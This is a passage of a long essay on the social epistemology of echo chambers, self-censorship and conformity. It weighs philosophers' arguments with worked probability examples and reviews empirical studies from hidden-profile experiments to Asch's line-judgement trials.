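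The teenager's mistake is that he fails to reconsider how far he should have trusted his parents when he learns more about everyone else. Trusting them was not itself the mistake. The failure is easy to miss because few people remember what each of their beliefs is based on, and correcting it might require him to set aside nearly everything he believes. He can therefore be blameless and still be more confident than his evidence allows. Nguyen makes a good case that the teenager is blameless, but it is less clear that he is reasonable.

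### Trusting people who agree with you

Begby argues that adults can also end up in echo chambers without doing anything irrational. He starts from the fact that agreement can be evidence. If you do some long division for the first time in years and then watch a good tutor use the same method, you should be more confident in your answer. Political opinions are harder to check, and people have no neutral list of whom to consult, so they have to judge who is well informed partly by what they already believe. If you think the evidence supports a policy, you should also think that its supporters are more likely than its opponents to have understood the evidence.

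An epistemic peer is someone whose judgement deserves about as much weight as your own. On Begby's account, you reasonably treat people who tend to agree with you as peers, and their agreement then makes you more confident. You will also notice that people who disagree with you about abortion tend to disagree with you about gun control and immigration. If they seem wrong about everything, you may regard them as "anti-peers", whose support for a view is a reason to doubt it. Their disagreement would then make you more confident in your own view.

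Whether you can judge people's reliability by how often they agree with you depends on where your own opinions came from. Suppose Nora is 70 per cent sure of her view on each of five political questions. She starts out thinking her neighbour is equally likely to be someone who gets such questions right four times in five or one time in five. She then learns that he disagrees with her on all five. If she reached her five views on separate evidence, she should now be 92 per cent confident that he is usually wrong. If he also disagrees with her on a sixth question, her confidence in her own answer should rise from 70 to 88 per cent.

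But perhaps Nora took all her views from a single outlook, which has a 70 per cent chance of being right about everything and is otherwise wrong about everything. In that case she should be only 70 per cent confident that her neighbour is usually wrong, and his sixth disagreement should not change her confidence, because all six amount to a single disagreement. Begby's argument relies on the fact that his opponents' errors are correlated, but his own side's errors may be too.

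Begby has another argument that doesn't depend on anti-peers. Much of what people say in political debate is meant to mislead, and political judgements involve values as well as facts. Someone who listened to everybody equally would take in a lot of deception, so relying on a circle of allies may be her best protection. Begby accepts that everyone might be better off in a less hostile public sphere, but he denies that one person can bring that about by trusting people who may be trying to deceive her.

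Bouwknegt finds support for this kind of account in computer simulations. In a model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, simulated researchers test a hypothesis, report their results honestly to everyone and revise their beliefs, but each gives less weight to results from people whose beliefs are further from her own. The community often splits into one group confident of the truth and another confident of a falsehood, and each ends up ignoring the other's results. In another model, by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, all the agents begin undecided and some still become trapped, through "sheer bad luck" in their position in the network.

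None of these simulated people have Oliver's vices. Whether they are rational depends on their rule for weighing evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall don't claim that the rule they use is rational for an individual, only that something like it is justifiable and hard to do without. A researcher's beliefs can be a clue to her competence, but once you know how she ran an experiment, they should matter much less to how you judge the result.

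Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, defends members on more general grounds. A detective who finds strong but misleading evidence against the butler should conclude that the butler did it. Levy thinks members of echo chambers often respond to misleading evidence just as properly. It makes sense to prefer the word of people who seem competent and well disposed towards you, and people who share your values often seem to be both. Since everyone relies on cues like these, he says, everyone lives in an echo chamber. He would improve the evidence that reaches people instead of trying to make them more rational.

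Critics worry that echo chambers contain two harmful feedback loops. Insiders become more confident when other insiders agree with them, and they dismiss outsiders' disagreement because they expected it. Levy replies that the two are inconsistent, because if an insider should ignore an outsider's disagreement because she expected it, she should also ignore another insider's agreement, which she expected too.

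Probability theory supports Levy. If Nora is 70 per cent sure of a claim and 90 per cent sure that a colleague will endorse it, his endorsement can reasonably raise her confidence to 78 per cent at most (0.7 divided by 0.9), however reliable he is. By the same reasoning, if she is 90 per cent sure that an outsider will deny the claim, his denial can reasonably lower her confidence only to about 67 per cent. As a group's agreement becomes more predictable, each new expression of it should count for less. This defence applies to people who weigh evidence correctly, and Levy admits that critics may doubt whether real people do. He answers that recent research has found fewer errors in how people weigh evidence than psychologists used to report.

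### From slight agreement to certainty

Hales (2025), in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, defends the much stronger claim that members who reason well can go from a slight leaning to complete certainty by repeating a process he divides into amplification, reflection and recursion. He thinks echo chambers form in a similar way to traffic jams, which can happen even when every driver is driving sensibly.

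In amplification, the group becomes more confident than its members. Hales takes the mathematics from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, heads will win 64.8 per cent of best-of-three contests and 68.3 per cent of best-of-five contests. In reflection, members learn how confident the group is and raise their own confidence closer to it. In recursion, they feed their new confidence back into the group and repeat the process.

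Hales imagines a group of 100 people who are each 55.2 per cent sure of a claim, and calculates that the group is 80 per cent sure. Each member then moves up to 56.5 per cent, which makes the group 90 per cent sure, and so on towards 100. The group figures are rough, since the chance of an outright majority is about 83 per cent in the first round and 89 per cent in the second. Hales also just assumes the rise to 56.5 per cent.

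A more serious difficulty is that the group's 80 per cent is information only about how members would vote, so a member who takes it as information about the filter, or the climate, has misunderstood it. Condorcet's result concerns the chance that a majority is right, and it needs voters who are independent and more likely than not to be right. Hales drops both conditions because he wants to explain how groups become confident, whether or not they are right. Without those conditions, his figure is the chance that most members would vote yes if each had a 55.2 per cent chance of doing so. Hales also applies the model to "The Nothing is prior to the Not and the Negation", a sentence that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered meaningless. Members who began at 60 per cent would become certain of that too, although it is neither true nor false.

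Hales bases his argument that members should follow the group on the Equal Weight View, which is that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. He imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. Four are 80 per cent sure that each person owes $45, and the fifth agrees but is only 60 per cent sure. It seems right that her confidence should move towards theirs. But if all five average their confidence, they will end at 76 per cent. Averaging can bring people's confidence closer together, but it can't raise anyone's above that of the most confident person in the group.

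Hales also appeals to a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann about people who start with the same probabilities and later learn different things. If their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal. Hales takes this to mean that members should keep adjusting to one another. But the hundred people in his example all began at 55.2 per cent, so they already agree and the theorem gives them no reason to adjust.

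In the last step, recursion, members count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Nora and two colleagues start at even odds, and each reads a different test report that favours the filter by 3 to 2. Each is then 60 per cent confident. When they compare notes, they should multiply their starting odds by 1.5 for each of the three reports, which gives about 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent. If each then hears that the other two are 77 per cent sure and treats this as fresh evidence, multiplying her odds by each of theirs, all three reach 97 per cent. Another round takes them to 99.998 per cent. They should have stopped at 77 per cent because they still have only three reports. If they had all read the same report, they should have stayed at 60 per cent.

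Hales gives three replies to the objection that members are recycling old information. One is that the objection assumes a bad outcome must come from bad reasoning, which the prisoners' dilemma shows to be false. In that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because each prisoner makes the choice that best serves his own aim. If Nora's aim is to be as confident as the reports warrant, she defeats it by becoming more than 77 per cent confident.

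He also cites Jennifer Lackey's point that people who judge a claim for themselves before passing it on add some support to it. That is a good reason to count each colleague's judgement once, but not to count it again when the colleague repeats it more confidently. Finally, Hales says that Aumann's theorem requires people to go on revising. But in such exchanges, what the other person says matters only because it reveals something about her evidence, so people should stop revising once it reveals nothing new.

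Hales may still be right about how people behave. If groups do escalate like this, he plausibly explains why faster communication would make polarisation worse. But a member who understood the process could predict that she would end up certain whether or not the claim was true, so her certainty should not reassure her. Levy's account, on which further agreement soon stops adding support, is a better guide to how confident she should be. If she became certain anyway, her mistake would be more forgivable than Oliver's, because from inside a group it is hard to tell whether other people are growing more confident because of new evidence or because of one another.

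### Closed groups that are right

Hales thinks that an echo chamber can be good for its members if it starts from the truth, and Lackey agrees. She asks what someone reading about the effect of climate change on wildlife would gain by clicking a button to see what a climate change denier thinks. In her view, some echo chambers are dangerous because of what they repeat, but there is nothing wrong with the structure itself.

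Ranalli and Malcolm disagree. They describe two people, Affirmer and Denier, who each read and discuss only their own side's views on climate change and distrust anyone who criticises those views. Affirmer's beliefs are true and come from reliable sources. But if someone tells her that the melting of Arctic ice is just part of a natural cycle, she may be unable to explain what is wrong with the argument. She lacks what Ranalli and Malcolm call criticism-answering reasons, and her echo chamber makes it hard for her to get them. If she stopped trusting the people on her side, she would have little else to support her belief.

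Ranalli and Malcolm conclude only that Affirmer is missing something valuable, because someone who can answer objections understands more and is less likely to lose a true belief. They don't claim that her belief is unjustified, that she lacks knowledge or that she has a duty to study her critics. One objection is that Affirmer could spend her time better by reading more climate science than by studying her critics. Ranalli and Malcolm reply that a person outside an echo chamber can weigh up both options and choose, whereas Affirmer has lost one of them.

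That is a fair point, but their claim that all echo chambers are harmful depends largely on their definition. They say a group that carefully examined its opponents' arguments and taught its members what was wrong with them would not be an echo chamber. The size of the loss also varies a lot. Affirmer might learn some physics by working out why the argument about Arctic ice fails, but she would learn much less from a careful study of Pizzagate.

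Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, asks whether it could ever be reasonable to stay in a closed group because its views are right. She uses "epistemic bubble" for any enclosed group that repeats the views it endorses while dissent is absent or ignored. She counts echo chambers as a special kind of bubble, so her argument covers both. She accepts that a bubble could in principle contain only truths. But she argues that a member who wants to stay for that reason needs to be justified in believing that the bubble's views are true. To check, the member would have to take dissenting views seriously, which would mean leaving the bubble.

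Sheeks also argues that checking a group before joining it does not help for long. A group that is right about climate change may later decide that everyone in rural Southern Appalachia is an uneducated bigot. Real groups also hold views on many subjects and are unlikely to be right about all of them. If a group endorses twenty independent claims that each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is only 36 per cent.

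Sheeks is right that members can't establish that their group is reliable by consulting only the group, but it doesn't follow that they can never reasonably stay. Someone who has stepped outside the group, compared it with its critics and come back can still rely on what she found, just as Nora can rely on last year's inspection of the fire alarm. The comparison becomes less useful as the group changes, so she should repeat it from time to time. She can also have good reason to rely on the group about the climate without thinking it is right about everything. Sheeks concedes that her argument might not apply to the actual world if Begby is correct about what is rational in a hostile environment, though she doubts that he is.

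### One group under several definitions

These philosophers disagree partly because they define echo chambers differently. Physicists who dismiss the inventors of perpetual-motion machines, for example, trust one another on the subject far more than they trust the inventors, and a physicist who came to believe in such machines would lose her colleagues' respect.

Physics looks rather like an echo chamber on Nguyen's definition. Physicists trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and they have to accept the conservation of energy, which gives them a reason to discredit anyone who rejects it. However, Nguyen also says that echo chambers discredit outsiders regardless of their merits, whereas physicists can point to a long record of failed perpetual motion machines. If disregarding merit is part of the definition, physics is not an echo chamber, and calling any group an echo chamber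 accuses it of unfounded distrust. If it isn't, physicists may be in an echo chamber and still be reasonable.

Benjamin Elzinga, whose account Levy discusses, instead defines an echo chamber by the repeated reinforcement of its members' beliefs. Distrust of outsiders may help sustain this reinforcement, but it isn't essential. Physicists hear about the conservation of energy in one lecture after another, so their field could qualify even if they read every inventor's letter with an open mind. They would be at fault only if they treated each lecture as another experiment and became surer as a result. Hales regards distrust as a consequence of confidence, since someone who is 99.99 per cent sure has little reason to read the letters. He would also call the physicists' field an echo chamber, but a good one, because they started from the truth.

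For Levy, the physicists and the inventors are both in echo chambers simply because they use signs of competence to decide whom to trust, though the inventors have their own ideas about who is competent. He would not criticise either group for this, but would look at the quality of the evidence each receives. For Ranalli and Malcolm, the answer depends on what happens to the letters. There is no echo chamber if lecturers give the designs to students as exercises in finding the flaw, but there is one if physicists throw the letters away and couldn't find the flaw if they tried. In that case, the echo chamber leaves the physicists worse off even though they are right. On Sheeks's definition, ignoring the letters would be enough to make the field a bubble, and she would tell the physicists to leave it.

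Bouwknegt follows Nguyen in separating exposure from trust, but accepts that problems with the two often occur together. The simulations suggest how hard it can be to tell these problems apart from the outside. Every simulated researcher receives everyone's results, so none is in a bubble. But once a researcher gives someone's results no weight, her beliefs develop exactly as they would if those results had never arrived. Similarly, an observer who knew only what the physicists believed could not tell whether they had read and rejected the letters or had never opened them.

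A more revealing test would be to send the physicists a surprising but careful measurement from someone who believes in perpetual motion. If they check how she made it, they are responding to her evidence. If they reject it because of her beliefs, they are following much the same rule that split the simulated researchers into two camps, and they are in the right camp only because they started close to the truth.

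## Checking whether punished dissent has skewed your evidence

Nora could weigh everything she hears correctly and still be misled if her colleagues are withholding evidence against the filter. She has heard of no bad test results, but the two people who asked to see the full results now eat alone, and anyone else with doubts will have noticed. Joshi's argument explains why knowing this should affect how sure Nora is that the filter removes lead.

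### From a penalty to a defeater

Joshi's argument is about people's incentives to share evidence. Suppose people who give evidence against a claim lose friends, invitations or promotions for it. If the penalty is severe enough, many of them will keep such evidence to themselves, while people with evidence for the claim will go on sharing it. Everyone gets most of their evidence from other people, so the evidence any one person gets is probably lopsided. This makes it more likely that she is missing evidence that would undermine her belief. Learning of the penalty tells her something about the quality of her own evidence, and she should be less confident than that evidence would otherwise warrant.

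The penalty is only a partial defeater, so she doesn't have to lower her confidence as much as she would if the missing evidence came to light. She may also have reason to think her evidence is representative despite the penalty, which would cancel the defeater.

Joshi builds on the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who argued in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015) that reflecting on how much relevant evidence we lack can itself defeat our beliefs. One of Ballantyne's worries is that a person's evidence may not be a fair sample of all the evidence there is. Joshi's argument is less sweeping because he identifies a particular cause of unfair samples. Hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes lung disease has read the studies, but unlike Nora, they have no special reason to think the evidence they haven't seen points the other way.

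The argument applies only where people are punished for their conclusions regardless of how good their evidence is. If Nora's colleagues shunned an engineer for careless measurements, the evidence she hears might even improve. Joshi imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who reported bad news have disappeared. The remaining economists publish graphs showing that the economy is thriving, and the data appear genuine. He thinks you should still be wary of their conclusions, but that you can trust Utopia's meteorologists and physicists much more, because the regime doesn't care which of two materials conducts electricity better.

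Nora's position would be different if she had never noticed who was eating alone. A colleague who works from home, for example, might know nothing about the lunches. On the view that Goldberg's *Unpossessed evidence revisited* attributes to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that colleague may be justified in believing that the filter works, even if the evidence she lacks prevents her from knowing it. This is no objection to Joshi, because something Nora does know weakens her justification.

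### Three engineers and a dam

Joshi illustrates the argument with three engineers who look after a dam. The dam supplies a community with power and irrigation, and local politicians are so invested in its success that nobody wants to cast doubt on it. All three know two reasons to think it will hold: the builders used the proper materials, and the structural engineering is sound. There are also three reasons to think it will break, but each engineer knows only one of them. The first knows that rainfall has been unusually high this year, the second that the spillway has design defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. All five reasons carry equal weight.

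The engineers all have the same two reasons to expect the dam to hold, and each has a different reason to expect it to break. Each reasonably concludes that it will hold, though all the evidence together suggests that it will break. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The engineers freely repeat the two reassuring facts, and each keeps quiet about the worrying fact that only they know.

Suppose that each reason favours its side by 3 to 1 and that everyone starts at even odds. Each engineer should then be 75 per cent confident that the dam will hold. Someone with all five reasons should be only 25 per cent confident. People living below the dam hear only the two reassuring facts, so they should be 90 per cent confident, although they have the least evidence.

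A vote would not help, because all three engineers would vote that the dam will hold. Someone who treated their opinions as independent would multiply 3 by 3 by 3, get odds of 27 to 1, and become 96 per cent confident. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example, in which three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts and each also knows a different exonerating one. Combining their separate verdicts with a formula produces a guilty verdict, but the jurors might acquit if they told each other all their evidence.

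Unlike the people below the dam, an engineer who thinks about the pressure has a clue that others may be withholding reasons, because she has withheld one herself. If she were sure that one of her two colleagues was withholding an equally strong reason, her confidence should fall from 75 to 50 per cent, and if she were sure that both were, it should fall to 25. She can't be sure of either, and she may happen to have the only bad news. Joshi concludes that she should still lower her confidence, and perhaps suspend judgement.

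### Heavy marbles

Another of Joshi's cases, adapted from Ballantyne, concerns a jar of 100 red and blue marbles. You shake the jar, take ten marbles from the top, and get eight blue and two red. If these ten are representative, you can be fairly confident that most of the marbles in the jar are blue. Then you learn that the red marbles are heavier, so they tend to sink when you shake the jar. The same ten marbles are now much weaker evidence that most are blue. Similarly, social pressure makes evidence against a claim less likely to surface.

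Joshi gives no percentages for this case, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose two jars are equally likely, one with 60 blue marbles and 40 red, the other with 40 blue and 60 red. If red and blue marbles are equally easy to draw, each blue marble favours the mostly blue jar by 1.5 to 1, and each red marble favours the other jar equally. The two reds cancel two of the blues. If we treat the draws as independent, the remaining six blues raise the odds of the mostly blue jar to about 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The table shows what happens when red marbles are harder to draw.

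| Chance of a red marble surfacing, compared with a blue one | Reds expected in ten draws from the mostly blue jar | Reds expected in ten draws from the mostly red jar | Confidence that the jar is mostly blue after drawing two reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.0 | 6.0 | 92% |
| A third | 1.8 | 3.3 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.6 | 1.3 | 30% |

In the last row, the two red marbles count for more than the eight blue ones. Ten draws from the mostly blue jar would usually produce one red marble or none, so two suggest there are a lot more underneath. Similarly, if Nora thought almost nobody would dare to question the filter, two colleagues questioning it would be a worrying sign.

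This matters even if you aren't sure that the red marbles are heavy. Suppose you give even odds to the reds being a third as likely to surface and to the draws being fair. Your confidence should then be about 67 per cent, closer to 60 than to 92, because drawing eight blues and two reds is nearly four times as probable if the reds are heavy.

Something may also cancel the effect of the weight. Joshi supposes that the red marbles contain iron filings and that a magnetic field in the room pulls them upwards. You can return to 92 per cent only if you know that the two forces balance exactly. In practice, a newspaper that pays well for stories about dangerous filters might act like the magnet, but Nora would have trouble working out how strong its effect is. The marble example doesn't settle how far she should lower her confidence or when pressure does no harm, because both depend on her whole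 situation.

Joshi acknowledges that evidence does not always work like a sample of marbles. One decisive test can outweigh a hundred weak arguments, and a good textbook is better for not being a random sample of what people have written on its subject. So Nora should ask whether the strongest evidence against the filter would have reached her, rather than count the points she has heard on each side.

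### Mill's condition

Joshi offers his argument partly as a reconstruction of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that we can be justified in relying on an opinion only if there is "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving" it. He said that people could not feel as sure as they did even of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. He was thinking less of the law than of stigma, particularly stigma that makes people lose their jobs. He wrote that shutting someone out of earning a living was as effective as putting him in prison.

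This looks too demanding. If the observations and publications available in 1859 supported Newton, a physicist was surely justified in believing him, whatever might have happened to his critics. Joshi replies that what happens to critics affects which observations and publications exist. A physicist with one small awkward result may decide that reporting it isn't worth the stigma, since it would change little on its own. As with the engineers, several people may make the same decision about different results. Pressure can also stop people from looking for evidence. In 1859 nobody had found the evidence that Newtonian physics fails in certain special conditions, so nobody was hiding it. A society that punished people for challenging Newton would have discouraged anyone like Einstein from looking for it.

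Read literally, Mill's condition is still too strong, since denying that the earth is round carries some stigma. Joshi's version is easier to accept because it makes confidence a matter of degree. The more people risk by objecting to a claim, the less the absence of objections counts in its favour. Freedom to object makes it more likely that someone will find and report a mistake in a theory, though it does not guarantee that the theory is true, as Newton's case shows.

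Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, applies the same reasoning to whole societies. He calls a community's stock of evidence, ideas and perspectives its "epistemic commons", and thinks social pressure can spoil it much as overfishing spoils the sea. His main example is the Chernobyl disaster, where officials suppressed evidence at crucial moments and many more people died as a result. He says that someone who looks only at the evidence presented to her won't notice what is missing. He also thinks the pressure is worst in the professions that supply everyone else with information. A journalist or an academic who dissents from educated opinion is more likely to lose work over it than a plumber is.

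Controlling evidence can create the same problem even when the intentions are good. Harris (2024), in *Social Evidence Tampering and the Epistemology of Content Moderation*, accepts that removing misinformation from social media can help users gain knowledge, because misinformation is misleading evidence. But users who know about this power may wonder what else moderators have removed, and the remaining evidence then carries less weight. This could happen even if everything the moderators removed was false.

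### Groups that don't pool what they know

The dam case has the structure of a "hidden profile", which psychologists have studied since the 1980s. The facts that everyone in a group shares favour one option, but facts scattered among the members make another option better. The standard experiment is by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985). In a simplified example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, three people choose between two candidates. They all know the same three points for candidate B and one point for A, and each knows one more point for A that the others don't. Each therefore sees three points for B and two for A, although the group has four for A. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the information, groups chose A 83 per cent of the time.

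Groups make much worse decisions when information is divided among their members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found such groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Discussion doesn't solve the problem, because people spend most of it on what they all already know. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis that found this pattern across 72 studies, with 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people.

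In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants according to the choice they made and gave them all the same preferences, so nobody had a reason to want a different result from the others. Most groups still chose the worse option, so not caring about the right answer doesn't fully explain such mistakes.

However, nobody in the standard experiment is punished for mentioning an awkward fact. Lightle and colleagues list other causes, such as having too much to remember and remembering best whatever supports one's first impression. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that repetition sways people. Shared facts come up more often, and listeners mistakenly treat each repetition as further evidence.

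So these experiments show that a good deal of evidence disappears even without pressure, not that pressure makes it disappear. That still makes it easier to believe Joshi's claim that pressure makes the problem worse. An experiment on disagreement supports him a little more directly. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), groups made better decisions if their members disagreed before the discussion began, and better still if one of them already favoured the right option. The main reason was that they discussed the question more intensively, an advantage that a group gives up if it punishes disagreement.

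### Silence that spreads

In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed what she called the "spiral of silence". She argued that people fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their own opinion is losing support tend to keep quiet, and those who think theirs is gaining it speak up. The losing opinion then seems rarer than it is, which gives the people who hold it another reason to say nothing. Joshi points out that the smaller side can win if its members are louder and better organised.

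Researchers usually test the spiral of silence theory by asking people how much support they think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) is a meta-analysis of 66 such studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between perceived support and speaking up was 0.10, which means that differences in perceived support account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how readily people speak. The effect was no weaker online. The correlation was 0.34 when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. This suggests that the theory, though intended to explain national public opinion, applies better to conversations between people who know each other.

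A correlation at a single moment does not show a spiral, and few studies have followed people over time. *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* did, surveying the same people three times about unemployment. Changes in how much support they perceived for their views were correlated with changes in how much they spoke, as the theory predicts. But the study covered only one topic, and something else could have caused both changes.

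### Pretending, and giving reasons for it

People under social pressure may pretend to agree rather than just stay silent. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and defined it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted by Econlib). A person's private preference is the one she would express without social pressure.

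Kuran thinks people who pretend to agree usually also misrepresent what they know, which he calls knowledge falsification, because pretending is not very convincing without reasons. Suppose one of Nora's engineers privately doubts the filter but wants to seem enthusiastic. He will mention the favourable tests and leave out the others, and he may repeat arguments he thinks are bad. This misleads Nora more than silence would. In the marble case, it would be like painting some of the red marbles blue.

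Kuran also describes a longer-term effect. Parents who dislike an institution but never dare to criticise it pass on to their children only the opinions they feel safe expressing. The children may then support the institution sincerely, because they have never heard what is wrong with it. Promising anonymity would not bring the objections back then, because nobody remembers them.

Kuran's evidence is mostly historical. He applied the theory to communism in Eastern Europe, where regimes that seemed to have wide public support collapsed one after another in 1989. The New Republic's review of the book quotes a Hungarian who said a year after the revolution that "you can't find a Communist anywhere". Kuran argues that many citizens had been hiding their discontent, and that once enough of them spoke out, it became safe for the rest to do so.

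The explanation is plausible, but the Hungarian's remark would also make sense if former supporters were now hiding their old opinions. Kuran himself expects this, because a revolution gives people who were content under the old regime a reason to claim they had always wanted change. So what people say after the pressure reverses is not a much better guide to their earlier opinions than what they said at the time. The theory is also hard to test by prediction, since it implies that nobody can foresee such upheavals.

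### What people say in public and in private

*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) reports the most direct test of whether social pressure makes public statements less informative. Braghieri asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with statements on topics such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. He promised some students complete anonymity and hinted to the rest that other participants might see their answers with their names.

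Students who thought others might see their answers gave answers 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students considered acceptable on campus. The shift was modest on average but much larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals. As a result, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as wide in private as in public.

A shift like this need not mislead anyone. If every student added two points to their real answer, a listener who knew this could subtract two to recover it. But if half of the students added four points and the other half added none, a public answer of 8 could mean 8 or 4, and the listener couldn't tell which. Braghieri therefore measured how much students' answers revealed about other things, such as their background and choices that involved real money. By this measure, public answers contained 25 to 50 per cent less information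 than private ones. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* gives 30 to 50 per cent for the published version, which added a second campus, San Diego.

Real listeners also lost information by misjudging whose public statements had shifted. When Braghieri paid other students to guess the results, they estimated the average shift between private and public answers fairly well, but most did not realise that it depended mainly on the speaker's political views. They therefore greatly overestimated how much a public statement revealed about the speaker's politics.

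These students were reporting attitudes, whereas Joshi's argument is about evidence. Someone can hide her opinion of a policy and still pass on a study that counts against it. Braghieri came closer to the evidence Joshi needs when he also asked students to write about whether it is acceptable to disrupt talks by controversial speakers. Those who expected an audience were more likely to defend the disruptions and less likely to mention freedom of speech. The pressure changed which considerations they raised as well as which side they took, as Kuran would expect.

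Surveys suggest that self-censorship is common, but they are less reliable for judging how much it distorts the evidence. Econlib reports that Northwestern University researchers interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan, and that 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. More than 80 per cent said they had handed in work that misrepresented their views to please a professor. A student who did this once in four years would count towards both figures. The researchers asked only about pretending to be more progressive, and a reader who looked for the original study could not find it. One commenter also questioned whether the 88 per cent had answered truthfully.

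*Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) compares people's private opinions with what they posted on six topics, including politics, health and religion, using a survey of 390 social media users and 20 interviews. People were less likely to post an opinion if they had a larger audience, posted rarely or expected little support. When they did post, they often adjusted what they said to fit what they thought the group believed. The study also cites earlier research in which nearly half of Americans said they censored themselves online. Such figures are only as accurate as people's reports of their own silence, and the study's "private" opinions are those people were willing to tell a researcher.

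Silence doesn't always deprive others of evidence, since some people say nothing because they realise they don't know. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which users who were asked to share only what they believed to be true became better at telling true content from false. Measuring how much evidence a listener has lost would require knowing what the silent people would have said, which opinion surveys rarely ask.

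### What Nora can check

The research supports the first step of Joshi's argument better for opinions than for evidence, and Nora can't use it to estimate whether a worrying result in her office is a third as likely to reach her as a reassuring one, or a tenth. But she could consider whether her colleagues would have snubbed someone who asked for the full results expecting them to be even better than the summary. If not, they are punishing people for a conclusion rather than for being a nuisance.

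She could also compare topics. If the engineers complain freely about the filter's price and slow flow but never about lead, social pressure may be keeping them quiet about lead. This is only a weak sign, because the filter may also remove lead very well. If someone had once reported a bad result on lead and kept their friends, that would be stronger evidence, and it would suggest that dissent about lead isn't punished.

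What she asks people also matters. If a visitor asked each engineer in private for an honest opinion, all three would say the dam will hold. If he asked for the most worrying fact each one knew, he would learn about the rainfall, the spillway and the outlet pipe.

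## Measuring how far people give way to a group

An engineer who says in a meeting that the dam will hold may believe it or may only be repeating what everyone else says. Most experiments on conformity record only what people say in front of a group, but some researchers have tried to find out what people believe by interviewing them afterwards, letting them answer in private or paying them to be accurate.

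### A minority of one

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the best-known of these experiments. Seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one showing a single line and the other showing three. Each man in turn said aloud which of the three lines was the same length as the single one. They did this for 18 pairs of cards. All but one of the men were confederates, people secretly working with the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student sat second from the end, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. The confederates had instructions not to argue with him, look straight at him or act surprised.

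Asch asked 123 students to match lines by length after hearing the rest of their group answer. In 12 rounds, the group unanimously chose a line that was between three-quarters of an inch and an inch and three-quarters too long or too short. The students gave wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time in those rounds. Of 37 other students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, 35 made no errors, and the error rate for all 37 was 0.7 per cent.

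Students varied widely, so this result doesn't mean that about a third of people conform. Twenty-nine students (24 per cent) never gave way, 27 per cent gave way at least eight times, and six students did so in all 12 rounds. Most students settled early on whether to go along with the group. Of the 94 who gave way, more than half had done so by the group's second wrong answer. Students who made no errors in the first six of these rounds averaged only a third of an error in the last six.

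### More opponents, or one ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports how often students gave wrong answers when Asch varied the number of people opposing them. Students facing one opponent were wrong 3.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 13.6 per cent with two opponents and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and with 15 the figure was 31.2 per cent.

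The students can't have been treating each answer as separate evidence. If each opponent's answer had favoured the wrong line by 3 to 1, three opponents would have favoured it by 27 to 1 and fifteen by about 14 million to 1. Perhaps the students suspected, as several told Asch, that the later speakers were copying the first. Or perhaps being alone bothered them, and they were just as alone against three people as against fifteen.

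The experiments with an ally support the second explanation. When one other person gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. Asch also tried a dissenter who always chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's choice. The students' errors still fell to 9 per cent, about as low as with a truthful ally, even though this dissenter did not confirm what they saw.

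The dissenter's answer also mattered. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the one in between, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were the same kind as the dissenter's. The students seem to have treated his answer as a compromise. A dissenter who is obviously wrong may also make people trust the rest of the group less, so he would affect what they believe as well as how alone they feel.

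In another version, an ally answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 students made no errors in those rounds. When he then joined the majority, the students began to give way about as often as people who had never had an ally. If he left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, their errors rose less. Most students liked the ally and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had stood firm.

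### Three ways of giving way

Asch interviewed each student straight after the experiment, first without revealing the trick and then after explaining it. He used the interviews to distinguish three kinds of yielding, which differ in how much the student's beliefs changed and whether the student knew he was yielding.

A very few students yielded at what Asch called the level of perception. They insisted, apparently sincerely, that all their answers had looked right to them. One man whom Asch had studied earlier went along with the majority in every round but one and said he had never reported an answer he thought was wrong. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to such people. He thought it more likely that they had become confused and adopted the majority's answer "without permitting themselves to know of their activity".

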